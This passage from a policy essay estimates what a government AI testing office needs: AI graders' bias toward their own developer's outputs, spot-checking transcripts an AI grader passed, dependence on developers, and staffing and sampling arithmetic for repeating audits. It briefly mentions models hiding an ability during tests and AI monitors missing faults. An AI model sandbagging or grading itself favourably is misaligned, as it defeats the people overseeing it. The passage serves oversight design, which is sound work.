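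Published benchmark scores are a weak guide to which model to use, because the benchmarks may have little in common with an evaluator's work. A testing office has to try the models on its own tasks.

Models can also be biased graders. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models scored their own summaries above others that human judges considered equally good. A model should therefore never grade a model from the same developer. A second grader from another company helps, but less than it seems to, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

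Staff can limit how many problems an AI grader might have missed by checking a random sample of the transcripts it passed. Suppose a model reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 300 as suspicious. The staff read all 300, plus a random 200 of the 9,700 it passed. If they find no problems in those 200, they can be 95 percent confident that the grader missed problems in no more than about 1.5 percent of the transcripts it passed, or about 145 transcripts. That may be good enough for common faults such as crashed tools. For signs that a model is hiding an ability, where one transcript could matter, the staff would have to read many more or search in a different way.

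The office would also depend on the companies it oversees. If it runs a developer's model on the developer's servers, it may expose its secret test questions. Commercial models refuse many questions about weapons, so evaluators may need special versions that only the developer can supply. The developer can change the model without warning, which makes it hard to compare this month's grading with last month's. Politics can also cut off access to a model. A Pentagon office that relied on Claude would have faced this problem when Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

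Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid most of these problems. The office could keep a fixed copy on its own computers and use it for secret material. But they are generally weaker than the best commercial models, and many of the strongest come from China, which creates a different security concern. A sensible office would use commercial models from at least two developers for ordinary work and an open-weight model for its secret tests. It would also plant known faults in every batch of transcripts to check whether each grader still finds them.

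### The smallest workable government team

The government already outsources some of this work. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds AI training data and tests, published a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, and the benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said the government has to analyze the report and make the policy decisions.

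The center needs chemists who can recognize wrong answers in the answer key and notice when a dangerous question is missing. It also has to consider the interests of its supplier, Scale. Meta bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025, and an American testing office would want to examine Meta's models.

A government that outsources as much as it safely can must still keep three jobs. It has to write the standards, because these include decisions about how much risk to accept. It has to repeat some of the tests, because an auditor's report would not reveal the auditor's honest mistakes. And it has to revoke licenses and defend its decisions. The July bill would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says that the developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.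 A government without its own experts would have to rely on witnesses from the auditor that the developer had hired.

The number of people this takes depends mostly on the number of audits. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes one sponsor as saying the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". Suppose there are six very large developers and six smaller ones. The six largest each get two regular verifier reports a year, which makes 12, and all 12 developers have an annual compliance audit, which adds another 12. Each of the six largest also releases or substantially changes a model six times a year, and a verifier assesses the model each time, which adds 36. The total is 60 audits a year.

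If the office repeats 10 percent of them, it has six repeats a year. Assume that each takes five people six weeks, or 30 staff-weeks. The repeats then take

60 × 0.10 × 30 = 180 staff-weeks

A full-time employee has about 40 working weeks a year after leave, holidays and training, so this is work for 4.5 people. The other duties add more:

| Duty | Assumption | Staff-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Write and revise standards | 5 fields, 40 weeks each | 200 |
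| Repeat audits | 6 audits, 30 weeks each | 180 |
| Read audit reports | 60 reports, 1 week each | 60 |
| Inspect licensed auditors | 8 firms, 10 weeks each | 80 |
| Investigate and revoke | 1 case, 80 weeks | 80 |
| Total | | 600 |

The work requires 15 full-time people. If each person stays two years and takes three months to learn the job, and each vacancy lasts six months, a trained person fills a post only 70 percent of the time. The office therefore needs about 22 posts to keep 15 trained people working, plus three support staff, for a total of 25.

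The government would need a larger budget even if it relied on private auditors. At IFP's rate of $350,000 each, a core team of 25 people would cost $8.75 million a year. That is nearly all of CAISI's $10 million appropriation, and it would leave little for computing, testing Chinese models or the center's other current work.

Outside auditors would still save the office a lot of hiring. Repeating all 60 audits would take 1,800 staff-weeks, or 64 posts on the same assumptions, compared with between six and seven posts for the 10 percent sample. If each repeat in the sample took 60 staff-weeks instead of 30, the number of expert posts would rise only from 22 to 28.

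The need to cover several fields limits staffing cuts more than the workload does. Fifteen people split evenly across five fields, such as cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, autonomous agents, model security, and statistics, would mean three per field. If one biologist leaves and another has to sit out a case because it involves a former employer, only one is left to repeat the test. Twenty-two expert posts is therefore close to the minimum, even with fewer audits.

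A 10 percent sample can also easily miss unsound audits. If three of the 60 audits are unsound and the office repeats six at random, it has about a 28 percent chance of picking at least one of the three. If three were unsound every year, the chance of having picked at least one would reach about 80 percent after five years.

The office can do better by repeating a few tests from every audit instead of all the tests from a few. Suppose each audit consists of 20 tests, and the office repeats two chosen at random from each. It would still repeat 10 percent of the tests and, at 1.5 staff-weeks per test, still spend 180 staff-weeks. If the three unsound audits each have five bad tests, the chance of finding at least one of those audits rises to about 83 percent. If each has only one bad test, the chance is about 27 percent, no better than before. Spreading the repeats is therefore better suited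 to catching general carelessness than a single well-placed error. It would also take somewhat more work in practice, since evaluators would have to arrange access to every model.

The office should use judgment to choose some of the tests it repeats. The best candidates are results that narrowly cleared a danger threshold, tests that found nothing after very few attempts, and audits by firms that get most of their income from one developer. It should choose the rest at random, so that auditors can't predict which tests they could safely neglect.

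Revoking a license leaves at least one developer without a verifier, perhaps for months if the other firms are busy or have conflicts of interest. The core team has to be able to step in. Ten of its 15 working experts could cover the most dangerous areas for one developer for three months, but they would have to postpone most of their work on standards. Without that capacity, the office would be under strong pressure to leave a bad auditor in place, much as prosecutors were with KPMG.
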